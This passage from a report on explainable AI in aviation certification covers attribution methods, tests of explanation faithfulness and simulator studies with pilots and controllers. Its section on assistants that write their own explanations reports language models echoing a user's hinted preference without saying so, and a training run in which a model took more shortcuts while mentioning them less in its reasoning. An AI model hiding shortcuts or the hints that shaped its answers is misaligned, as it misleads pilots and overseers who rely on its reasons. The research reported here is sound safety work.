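Here a is the runway margin, b is the fuel margin on arrival and c is the crosswind, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An average airport has values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 and scores 0.9. Elm, a fictional airport, has values of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 and scores 1.1. The only other candidate, Fern, scores 1.0, so the assistant recommends Elm.

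In a formula that only adds its inputs together, the order of revealing them makes no difference. Each Shapley value is just the weight multiplied by the difference from the average:

| Input | Weight | Average airport | Elm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway margin | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Fuel margin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Crosswind | −3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, raising the score from 0.9 to 1.1. Elm scores well because of its fuel margin, despite a slightly short runway. Crosswind has the largest weight in the formula but contributes nothing here, because Elm's crosswind is exactly average.

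Gradient saliency would rank the inputs differently, with crosswind first and fuel last, because the slopes are 2, 1 and 3 at every airport. LIME would give roughly the same weights. If LIME were limited to two inputs and varied all three by similar amounts, the best fit would leave out fuel, which has the largest Shapley value.

Counterfactuals show what would change the recommendation. With everything else unchanged, Elm would drop below Fern if its fuel margin fell below 0.8, its runway margin fell below 0.35, or its crosswind rose above about 0.23. The crosswind change is the smallest, a rise of about 0.03. So crosswind, which contributed nothing to Elm's score, is the input that could most easily overturn the recommendation. Pilots would want to know this, since the wind can change in minutes.

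The explanation also depends on which airport Elm is compared with. Suppose Fern's values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Compared with Fern, Elm loses 0.8 points on runway but gains 0.3 on fuel and 0.6 on crosswind, so it leads by 0.1 overall. Crosswind is the main reason for the recommendation in this comparison, although it contributed nothing in the comparison with an average airport, and both calculations are correct.

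Pilots choosing between Elm and Fern need to know how the two airports differ, not how each compares with the average airport. A useful message might be "Elm: less crosswind and more fuel than Fern, but shorter runway. Choose Fern if Elm's crosswind increases." An engineer who wants to know why the assistant gives Elm an unusually high score would prefer the comparison with the average. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how people generate explanations, distinguishes why, why-not, what-if and how-to questions, as well as questions about general patterns. Zhong argues that the question, the audience and the context should guide the procedure. The example supports this, because all of these calculations are "local", so the term does not help a designer choose between them.

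The term "post-hoc" would not help either. Anyone can work out these numbers directly from the formula, so the explanations are intrinsic. If a neural network produced the scores, engineers would need post-hoc methods to get the same kinds of numbers, though the display could show an identical message. A certifier can accept the formula's message after checking the arithmetic, but would also need evidence that the post-hoc method describes the network correctly if a network produced the scores.

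### From one output to the whole model

Engineers can build a global explanation out of local ones. Cantero and colleagues note that SHAP explains individual predictions, and that engineers can summarise each input's contributions over many cases to get a view of the whole model. One common summary is the average size of these contributions, ignoring their signs.

Suppose the airports in the test data typically differ from the average by 0.2 in runway margin, 0.3 in fuel margin and 0.05 in crosswind. Multiplying by the weights gives average contributions of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15. Runway is now the most important input and crosswind the least, even though crosswind has the largest weight. In a windier region where crosswind typically differs by 0.2, its average contribution would be 0.6 and it would come first, even though the assistant itself would be the same.

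A global summary of this kind therefore describes how a model behaves on a particular set of data. If the data came from calm summer flights, a certifier could wrongly conclude that crosswind hardly affects the assistant's output. An applicant should calculate the summary over the whole ODD and state which data it used.

Local explanations can also differ from one another and all be correct. Suppose a system recommends diverting if there is smoke, a fuel leak or a medical emergency, and all three occur on one flight. Each is enough to justify the recommendation, so three people could give three different correct reasons for it. A global explanation must include all three inputs because it has to cover every possible flight. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows more generally that global explanations based on sufficient reasons are unique, whereas the number of local ones can grow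 exponentially. An investigator who receives one sufficient reason should therefore ask whether there were others, because fixing the fuel leak alone would not have changed the recommendation.

Some of the most useful explanations during development cover a group of cases, which puts them between global and local. For example, if a runway detector makes much larger errors on snow, engineers need to know what goes wrong across all the snowy images. Innani and colleagues include a regional scope between local and global, but it refers to parts of a tissue slide, not to groups of cases. EASA has no name for explanations that cover a group of cases, although its table of needs includes explaining poor performance in parts of the input space.

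### Which audience needs which type

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global explanations may matter most for scientific understanding or for detecting bias, and local ones for justifying a specific decision. This agrees fairly well with EASA's division. Detecting bias belongs to development explainability, while a pilot who sees a recommendation on the display wants to know whether that recommendation is justified. But Doshi-Velez and Kim offer their suggestion as a hypothesis, and they list the time available and the user's expertise as separate factors. Cima and colleagues likewise separate what an explanation is about, who receives it and how easy it is to understand. They predict that everyone will use output-level explanations and that everyone except operators will use system-level ones.

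The prediction about operators is too strong, because much of the latent explainability that pilots acquire in training is global. "Crosswind counts three times as much as fuel" is a global explanation of the simplified assistant, and a pilot who remembers it can predict how a change in the wind will affect the ranking. The display can also include global information. EASA's suggestions for relevant content include the system's usual reasoning, which is not specific to any one output. Pilots rarely have time to study a global explanation during the flight, so the restriction comes more from their workload than from their role.

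Explanations for pilots also do not have to be post-hoc. When a monitor withholds an output, as with the out-of-date weather reports, the rule it applied is the explanation. A system built around an opaque network can therefore give its end users many intrinsic explanations. EASA's two levels do not cover these because both concern only the trained component.

Investigators start with one event, then examine similar cases. If a reflection made the model misplace a runway corner, they could identify the reflection by covering parts of the recorded image, then repeat the test on images of other wet runways. Certifiers first need general evidence about the model, but Cima and colleagues also expect regulators to use output-level explanations during testing, for instance to find out whether two failures have the same cause.

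Engineers regularly use both types. The reliance on snow was a fault of the whole classifier, but explaining its classification of a single husky was enough to raise suspicion of it. Engineers would then have to test many pictures with and without snow to confirm it. In aerospace, Cantero's group cites work that applied LIME and SHAP to neural networks that monitor the condition of aircraft, and LIME to a system that detects anomalies in spacecraft signals. Both methods explain individual predictions, and the explanations' likely readers are technical specialists. Outside aerospace, a survey by Bhatt and colleagues (2020), cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting.

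End users are therefore not the main audience for local explanations, even though they mostly need local ones. EASA lets applicants use the same methods for both audiences, but the two audiences may need different results. An engineer may find the hangar problem after studying a saliency map for ten minutes, while a pilot who glances at the same map for two seconds sees a few bright spots near a runway. The map is a "local, post-hoc" explanation in both cases, but the applicant would still have to show the certifier that it accurately reflects the network and, through simulator tests, that pilots can use it.

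## Whether an explanation is true to the model

The first of those two tasks falls under EXP-17, the objective on validity, for which EASA offers no means of compliance. Applicants could borrow a test from the research literature, but they would have to choose carefully. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 metrics for judging explanations.

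### Understandable, faithful and correct

A message can be understandable to the pilot, faithful to the model or correct about the world, and none of these guarantees the others. Suppose the diversion assistant is a neural network that advises against two airports.

The first message is "Birch: crosswind 35 knots, over limit". The wind at Birch is 35 knots, and any pilot would understand the message. But the network ranks Birch lower because few flights in its training data landed there, and it would do the same on a calm day. The message is understandable and correct but not faithful to the model. If the wind drops, the pilots will wrongly expect Birch to move up the list.

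The second message is "Alder: runway closed". The network did reject Alder because of a closure notice, so the message is faithful to the model as well as understandable. But the notice expired this morning, so the message is wrong about the runway. It is less dangerous than the first message because pilots who have just heard another aircraft land at Alder can see the mistake and overrule it.

An explanation can also be faithful and correct but useless in flight, as a list of 30 contributions to three decimal places would be.

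Miró-Nicolau's group similarly distinguishes the features that determine the right answer from those that influence the model. An explanation method should report the second kind, even if the model relies on a coincidence. For the landing aid, an experienced pilot would probably approve of a saliency map that highlights the threshold markings. But if the network actually relies on hangars, that map is false, and a faithful map would highlight the hangars. Asking experts whether an explanation seems sensible therefore doesn't test its faithfulness.

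### Removing what the explanation marks as important

The most common test of faithfulness is to remove the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. If the explanation ranks the parts correctly, the output should fall quickly.

Suppose the runway detector reports a runway with a confidence of 0.96, and two methods produce different saliency maps for the image. Map A ranks the hangars first, then the threshold markings, then the runway edges. Map B ranks the markings first, then the edges, then the hangars. Engineers cover these areas in grey one after another, in the order each map gives, and run the network again each time:

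| Areas covered | Confidence, map A's order | Confidence, map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| First | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| First two | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of the last three rows | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The average is a simple version of the deletion score, where lower is better. Map A scores better because covering the hangars cut the network's confidence by more than half, while covering the markings barely reduced it.

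Two related measures use only the top-ranked areas. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing them, so higher is better. Here it is 0.56 for map A and 0.06 for map B. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so lower is better. Suppose the confidence is 0.20 with only the hangars visible and 0.35 with only the markings visible. The drops are then 0.76 for map A and 0.61 for map B, so map B scores better on this measure. The network's confidence depended on the hangars, but the hangars alone were not enough to keep it high.

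Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three established measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts for an altered input and the change that actually occurs.

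The Elm recommendation shows why infidelity can disagree with other measures. In that formula, raising the crosswind by 0.1 lowers Elm's score by 0.3, exactly as the formula's weights predict. The Shapley value for crosswind was zero, so it predicts no change and does badly on infidelity. The Shapley value was still correct, because it compared Elm with an average airport rather than measuring the effect of a change in the wind.

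Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators must first decide what the explanation is supposed to claim, then choose which altered inputs would test that claim and how to combine the results. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse loans. The approach would also suit EXP-17, since a certifier could ask the applicant to write down what each message claims before testing it. Averaging the results would be a doubtful choice for aviation, because an assistant could have a very high average even if its messages were right on nearly every quiet flight but wrong whenever there was smoke in the cabin.

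### What to put in the gap

Engineers also have to fill the removed area with something, and the choice affects the result. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs, using fill-ins such as black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill-in. An applicant could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing a fill-in that suits it.

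Picard and colleagues proved that the problem arises even for a model that only adds up weighted inputs, so it is not limited to neural networks. If engineers replace the removed inputs with zeros, the best possible score goes to a group of methods that includes integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. If they add random noise instead, plain gradient saliency is among the best methods.

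The reverse test, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, gave steadier rankings. But about 80 percent of the methods' score came from images very unlike the training data, so the steadiness is little reason to trust the rankings. None of the existing fill-ins both removed the information and left an image of a kind the network was trained on.

Miró-Nicolau's group avoids this problem by training the model on images with parts missing. The images show artificial birds made of a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body. Removing the wings reveals the background behind them, and because the training images included wingless birds, the drop in the model's output is a fair measure of how much the wings mattered. The group used this approach to obtain reference answers for images, tables and time series. It then tested nine widely used explanation methods, including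 LIME and SHAP, against those answers and found significant limitations.

An applicant could do something similar for runways by rendering the same approach in a simulator with and without hangars. This wouldn't require a grey patch, but the applicant would still have to show that the network responds to rendered images as it does to real ones.

### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained network at all. In the first of two tests, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that describes the network should change completely.

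In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which marks the regions where a late layer of the network most influences the output, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map.

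Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes and involves no training. The two looked strikingly similar. This is a problem for runway detection because the network should use the edges of the runway. A method that only traced outlines would make the network look sound to a certifier, even if the network relied on hangars.

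The test is now a routine precaution. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and the maps changed a great deal when the weights changed. An applicant has little excuse for skipping the test, but a map that passes could still misrepresent how the network reached its result, because the test shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

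### What contributions cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between this output and the average one. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the contribution it would have had alone.

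An assistant that scores airports on crosswind alone illustrates the limit. Suppose an airport scores 1.0 in today's 15-knot crosswind, and the average score is 0.8. Because crosswind is the only input, a complete method has to attribute the whole +0.2 difference to it. Two assistants with this same score and average would therefore get the same explanation, even if a 16-knot crosswind would raise the score in one and lower it in the other.

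The proof generalises this. For any behaviour near the input, there is a model that behaves that way and receives any contribution one cares to name, provided the models are flexible enough, as neural networks are. So if someone uses only the contributions to decide between two possible behaviours, then in the worst case

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of recognising the behaviour when it is present and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Tossing a coin gives a sum of exactly 1.

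Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since explanations might work better on real networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on almost every data set. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result probably makes the methods look worse than they would be in practice, because the experiments tested single pixels, while an engineer would ask about a whole object, such as a hangar.

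*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect (about 0.26 to 0.28) and had no significant correlation with its direction. A pilot would need the direction to know whether more wind would raise or lower an airport's ranking.

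*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Large airports, for instance, tend to have both long runways and good fire services. One network could rely on runway length and another, equally accurate, on fire services, so the same ranking for both would be false for at least one. This matters less for a model that is frozen at approval, because the ranking only has to be faithful to that model. After retraining, though, the applicant should check the explanations again, even if the accuracy has not changed.

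### Testing the message directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about the model and then running it many times. In their example, the question is whether changing ten inputs by 5 percent moves the output by more than 1 percent. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect at least 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. On the same assumptions, one input would take five runs, and thirty inputs would take about two trillion.

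This is encouraging for messages to pilots, which seldom name more than a few inputs. If the assistant displays "Cedar: runway too short", engineers can lengthen Cedar's runway in the input data and see whether the network still rejects the airport. If it does, the message may be false, or Cedar may have a second defect that is also enough to rule it out. To find out which, they can shorten the runway of an airport that the network accepts to Cedar's length. If the network now rejects that airport, a short runway is enough. The first test corresponds to comprehensiveness and the second to sufficiency, and it makes sense to run both for this message.

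Engineers could repeat this for thousands of simulated flights and report how often each kind of message is wrong in each situation. *XAI-Units* (2025) applies a similar idea to explanation methods, using small tests modelled on the unit tests programmers write for code. It notes that most existing metrics only roughly show how a method compares with others, because nobody knows the correct explanation. A certifier could more easily judge an error rate for a specific message.

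### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

In a 2018 paper, Rudin argues that developers should avoid the problem by not using an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it, and the reader doesn't know where it is wrong. Rudin also disputes that accuracy requires opacity. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, simple models often do as well as complex ones.

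The first argument is strongest against simplified copies of a whole model and weaker against modest claims about one output. For example, "On a dry runway, Cedar would have ranked first" does not describe the whole network, and running the model once can show that the claim is exactly true.

The second argument fits the diversion assistant well because the assistant's inputs, such as runway length, fuel and crosswind, are quantities pilots already understand. A certifier could reasonably ask the applicant to also build a small decision tree or a points system and show how much worse it performs than the network. If the difference is negligible, the network is hard to justify.

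Simple models are much harder to use on camera images. A decision tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would fail if the runway appeared in a different part of the picture, and nobody could read it. Engineers could instead give a simple model better inputs, such as the length and angle of every line in the image. But Lipton argues that simple models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with networks, and that those inputs can be as hard to understand as a network.

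For images, Rudin suggests a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts learned in training, so that it can show the examples behind its answer. This helps, but a deep network still computes the similarity, and two patches it scores as similar may not look alike to a person. Tracing a result to a patch with the classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* likewise shows where the evidence was but not how the network used it. A patch is also far larger than the two pixels that matter on approach.

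The landing aid offers a possible compromise. Its designers could have trained one large network to turn images directly into steering guidance, but their network only finds the runway's corners. Limiting the network to this task keeps the opaque part of the system small, and people can check its output against the picture. For systems that depend on cameras, this is probably the most useful way to apply Rudin's advice.

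### Assistants that write their own explanations

EASA mentions conversational interfaces as a way for a system to keep the end user aware of the situation. A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose without a separate explanation method. Such an explanation is easy to understand, but it is another output of the model and is not guaranteed to describe how the model arrived at its answer.

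Suppose a captain types, "I'm thinking Birch. What do you suggest?" The assistant recommends Birch and cites the weather. It might have recommended Alder if the captain had not mentioned Birch. In that case, the assistant is repeating the captain's own opinion as if it were independent advice.

Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it when the hint affects the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before giving an answer. It cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which the working acknowledged some kinds of hint only 25 percent of the time. Its own data include 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint:

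| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the working | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In both | about 32% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases, compared with about an eighth for someone who also read the working. The working is usually far too long to read in flight, so a pilot would see only the answer, while an engineer or investigator could read both. These figures come from a keyword search, which can count a passing mention as an admission, so the true rates of omission may be higher.

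It is hard to tell how much higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic methods to judge how often written reasoning was faithful, and got 69.7 percent from one and 82.6 percent from the other. The methods disagreed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints about what the user wanted to hear, so the figures are least reliable for cases like the captain's. In every model family studied, hints involving social pressure produced less faithful reasoning than hints involving breaking a rule.

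Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

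This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. But an aviation company could easily make a similar mistake by deliberately training an assistant to write explanations that pilots rate highly. That would reward reasons that sound good, and the assistant might learn to leave out the ones that don't.

In a safer design, conventional software would work out the reason, for instance by rerunning the ranking with one input changed, and the language model would only put that reason into words. Engineers could then compare each sentence with the computed reason. This design would be less flexible than a free conversation and would not suit the exchange of arguments that EASA expects at Level 2B, for which no comparably simple check exists.

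### Why the pilot's explanation depends on the developer's access

None of these checks is possible from the pilot's seat. A pilot sees one output for one situation and cannot ask the network what it would have done without the hangars. The checks need different kinds of access:

| Check | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Change the stated reason and run the model again | The installed version of the model, with control over its inputs |
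| Remove the areas that a map marks as important | The same, plus a justified choice of fill-in |
| Replace the weights with random numbers | The weights |
| Shuffle the labels and retrain | The training data and the training process |
| Look for influences missing from a language model's answer | Control over its inputs, and preferably its written working |

A certifier could do the first two on a finished product, but the others need the developer's cooperation. An applicant who bought a language model as an online service might not be able to do them either, because the supplier may withhold the weights and the working.

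EASA's statement that development methods "may be used" for operational explanations therefore seems too weak for EXP-17. When the reason in an explanation comes from a trained network, applicants can only show that it is valid by experimenting on the network, which is development work. A Level 1B assistant of low criticality might otherwise need little development explainability, but it would still need enough to support what it tells the pilot. Ordinary software tests can, however, confirm a reason that comes from conventional software, such as a monitor that withholds advice because the weather reports are too old.

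The applicant also has to test the final wording. The analysis behind the emergency message about Cedar was correct, but leaving out "if wet" made the message misleading.

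## What tests with pilots and controllers have found

A pilot who receives an accurate, clearly worded explanation from an AI system can still make a worse decision than without it. Only tests with users can show whether this happens. Researchers have run a number of these tests in simulators, mostly in Europe, but have measured users' opinions far more often than their decisions.

### Liking, trust and appropriate reliance

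Ternus (2024) had 18 pilots in an A320 cockpit simulator test an assistant that monitors a flight's route and identifies alternate airports. The pilots were willing to use the system, and its interface scored well for usability. These are good signs, but people can like and trust a display that misleads them, so a pilot might still follow the assistant to the wrong airport. Workload ratings and response times show whether a display is tiring or slow to use, which matters in a cockpit, but they don't show whether the decision was sound.

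For safety, the most informative measure is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and ignoring right advice is under-reliance. An acceptance rate can't distinguish them. Suppose pilots receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad, first without reasons and then with them:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
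|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 64 | 70 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 6 | 16 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 14 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 86% |
| Sound decisions (good accepted plus bad rejected) | 78 | 74 |

Pilots accept six more good recommendations and ten more bad ones, so acceptance rises by 16 points but they make four fewer sound decisions. A company could still present the higher acceptance as a success. The harm is probably greater than the net loss of four suggests, because accepting a good recommendation may save a few minutes, while accepting any of the bad ones could put the aircraft at a dangerous airport.

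Researchers outside aviation have seen this pattern. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, cite this among several studies in which explanations encouraged blind trust, sometimes even in experts. They also cite an experiment in which explanations reduced over-reliance under certain conditions, and several in which showing the model's confidence helped, provided the confidence was well calibrated. Most such experiments gave simple, artificial tasks to members of the public, so they are weak evidence of how professionals would behave, though they are a good reason to test pilots and controllers.

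### Advice for controllers on aircraft conflicts

Most tests with controllers concern conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In the European project MAHALO, researchers asked whether an AI should solve conflicts the way the individual controller would, or explain solutions that might differ from the controller's. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report results for 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

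The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and advised a turn when it detected a conflict. The advice copied the controller's own habits, followed those of the group, or came from an optimiser that ignored both. The controllers saw it in one of three forms:

- a line showing the advised heading
- the line and a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict
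- the line, the diagram and a short text with the reason and the distance at which the aircraft would pass

Each controller worked through all nine combinations for two conflicts. The form of the advice had no significant overall effect on any measure. If anything, controllers responded less favourably as the explanation grew. In one of the Italian conflicts, however, more explanation raised agreement with the group's solution and lowered it for the other two kinds of advice.

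The controllers may have had little left to understand. In Sweden, they typically rated their understanding of the personalised advice at 5 or 6 out of 6 when they saw only the line. That group had 16 years' experience on average, and two aircraft converging at the same height is a familiar problem to controllers with that much experience.

The explanation did make the AI's target distance between aircraft more obvious. The target was about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers have their own preferred distances, and those whose habits were close to the target generally responded better to the AI's advice than the others did. In one Italian conflict with the full explanation, the half of controllers whose habits were closest to the target typically left the distance unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles.

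Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help controllers decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that controllers who understand the advice better may well accept it less often. That seems right, but their experiment couldn't show that explanations help people reject unsafe advice, because the optimiser always aimed for more than the required five miles of separation. Controllers who changed its solution were mostly expressing a preference.

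Low acceptance can also reflect dislike of automation. In an earlier project, MUFASA, researchers showed 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions as if a computer had produced them. The controllers accepted these more often and faster than other solutions, but sometimes rejected their own work. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) followed this up with 14 controllers, examining whether the causes were inconsistency, bias against the source or the way the display presented the solution.

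*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another account of MAHALO, uses the label "Perfect AI" for a system that matches the controller's approach and makes its reasons clear. The label is too generous, because an AI that had copied a controller's bad habit and explained it well would also earn it, and the controller would be the person least likely to notice the problem.

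### When controllers preferred no explanation

The ARTIMATION project compared visual explanations more directly. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. The participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied an algorithm's solution for up to a minute and then drew their own solution.

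The simplest display showed only the solution, with the turns to order and how close the aircraft would come to each other. A heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would meet another. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the last moment the controller could act.

| | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
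| Experts' understanding of how the solution arose (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students' understanding (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Experts who preferred it | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Students who preferred it | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Participants gave the displays meant to explain the solution lower ratings for understanding than the display that showed only the solution. Among the experts, this difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the explanations didn't help than that they did harm. Stated trust didn't differ significantly between the displays either. The experts' brain activity may have reflected a more positive first reaction to the storyboard than to the plain solution, but this could also have been due to chance.

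The experts said the plain display was clearer and let them decide faster. It also resembled the tools they already knew, and limited training and one warm-up scenario per display could hardly remove that advantage. The heat map covered other information on the radar screen. Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when controllers have very little time and using them in training and after operations instead.

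The results on work performance come from asking participants whether the tool would make them faster or more accurate, so it's impossible to tell whether the explanations led to better solutions. The project's other tool, which predicts flight delays, has even less evidence behind it. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, records an offline test with nine participants.

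Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, drew joint lessons from MAHALO and ARTIMATION and presented them to EASA's experts. They suggest that when time is short, a controller may only need to be told how far apart the aircraft will pass. They want fuller explanations mainly where the controller and the system disagree. This is sensible because the controller then has something to resolve, but it would not help when both make the same mistake.

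They also argue that a system does not necessarily have to be transparent as long as it is effective. This is harder to accept, because a system that is effective on average can still be wrong about the two aircraft on the screen, and the controller has to judge its advice for those two aircraft.

Explanations helped controllers find faults in the simulated agents of the UK's Project Bluebird. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, controllers thought aloud while watching two agents, and could see which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. One agent, Falcon, also displayed its plans for every aircraft, which the controllers found useful but "a lot to interpret". The simpler agent, Hawk, was usually easy to follow, but it baffled them when it kept steering an aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation. Their trust fell when they saw an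 agent repeat a mistake. These observations are preliminary, and there was no version without explanations for comparison. They are still a better sign than high approval ratings, because the controllers were using the displays to criticise the agents.

### Flow planning and go-around warnings

Time pressure is not the only reason for the lukewarm response to explanations. The TAPAS project tested a tool for staff who plan traffic flow a day ahead and have time to read. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes a three-day simulation with staff from the Spanish air traffic service. The AI delayed flights on the ground to prevent overcrowded sectors. A decision tree that imitated the AI gave reasons for and against each flight's delay, and planners could follow the whole calculation in ten-minute steps.

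The planners found the explanations appropriate but too detailed. They didn't expect to consult the step-by-step calculation in daily work, though they thought it would probably be useful for certification and training. In EASA's terms, the developers had given end users a lot of development explainability. The planners wanted to know what effect a solution would have on a whole sector, how many flights it would affect and how much delay it would save.

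The planners also felt they would need few explanations if the system acted by itself under their supervision. They already trust an algorithm that allocates delays without giving reasons, because it solves the problem. Trusting a system without explanations is reasonable for a task whose results planners see every day, but much less so for a diversion assistant that a pilot may need twice in a career.

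The SafeOPS project built a model to predict go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. It used SHAP to explain both single predictions and the model as a whole. Go-arounds happen about three times in 1,000 approaches in Europe. If a controller has just cleared another aircraft for take-off, the two aircraft may come too close, so a few seconds' warning could be valuable.

EASA published its first guidance midway through the project. Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022) later compared their work with it in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. They suggested classifying the tool as Level 1B and found that they had largely met the objectives on describing the system and its users. They had not assessed security or ethics, or studied reliability thoroughly, and they considered the lack of data quality requirements the most important gap. They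 had identified the controllers and pilots but not the maintainers, inspectors and others who might need information about the system. They summarised EASA's explainability objectives but did not check their work against each one.

In their risk analysis, Beller and colleagues note that a controller could take the absence of a warning as a promise that the aircraft will land. Suppose the model catches two of the three go-arounds in 1,000 approaches and gives one false alarm. It then gives no warning on 997 approaches, one of which ends in a go-around. The absence of a warning is still useful, because the risk of a go-around is then about one in 1,000 instead of three in 1,000, but it doesn't guarantee a landing. Attaching a reason to each warning can't prevent this misunderstanding, because it arises when no warning is displayed. Beller and colleagues therefore want controllers to be trained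 not to base take-off clearances on the absence of a warning.

Some of the controllers consulted would have been content with a fast, reliable signal that a go-around had already begun. Such a signal would be simpler and need much less explaining.

### Airline pilots choosing where to divert

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring appropriate reliance. They put 32 airline pilots, one at a time, in a desktop A320 simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

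- **Table only:** runway, weather, fuel and flying time for each airport, with no AI.
- **Recommendations:** once an emergency began, the system ranked the airports, marked up to three as recommended, and coloured any figure that barely met or failed its criteria.
- **Continuous support:** the system coloured possible problems throughout the flight but never recommended an airport.
- **Both:** continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

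The researchers tested over-reliance with a flight to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, a power cut closed the airport. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, but did not account for the other aircraft that would be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table. They counted pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic as over-reliant.

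| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

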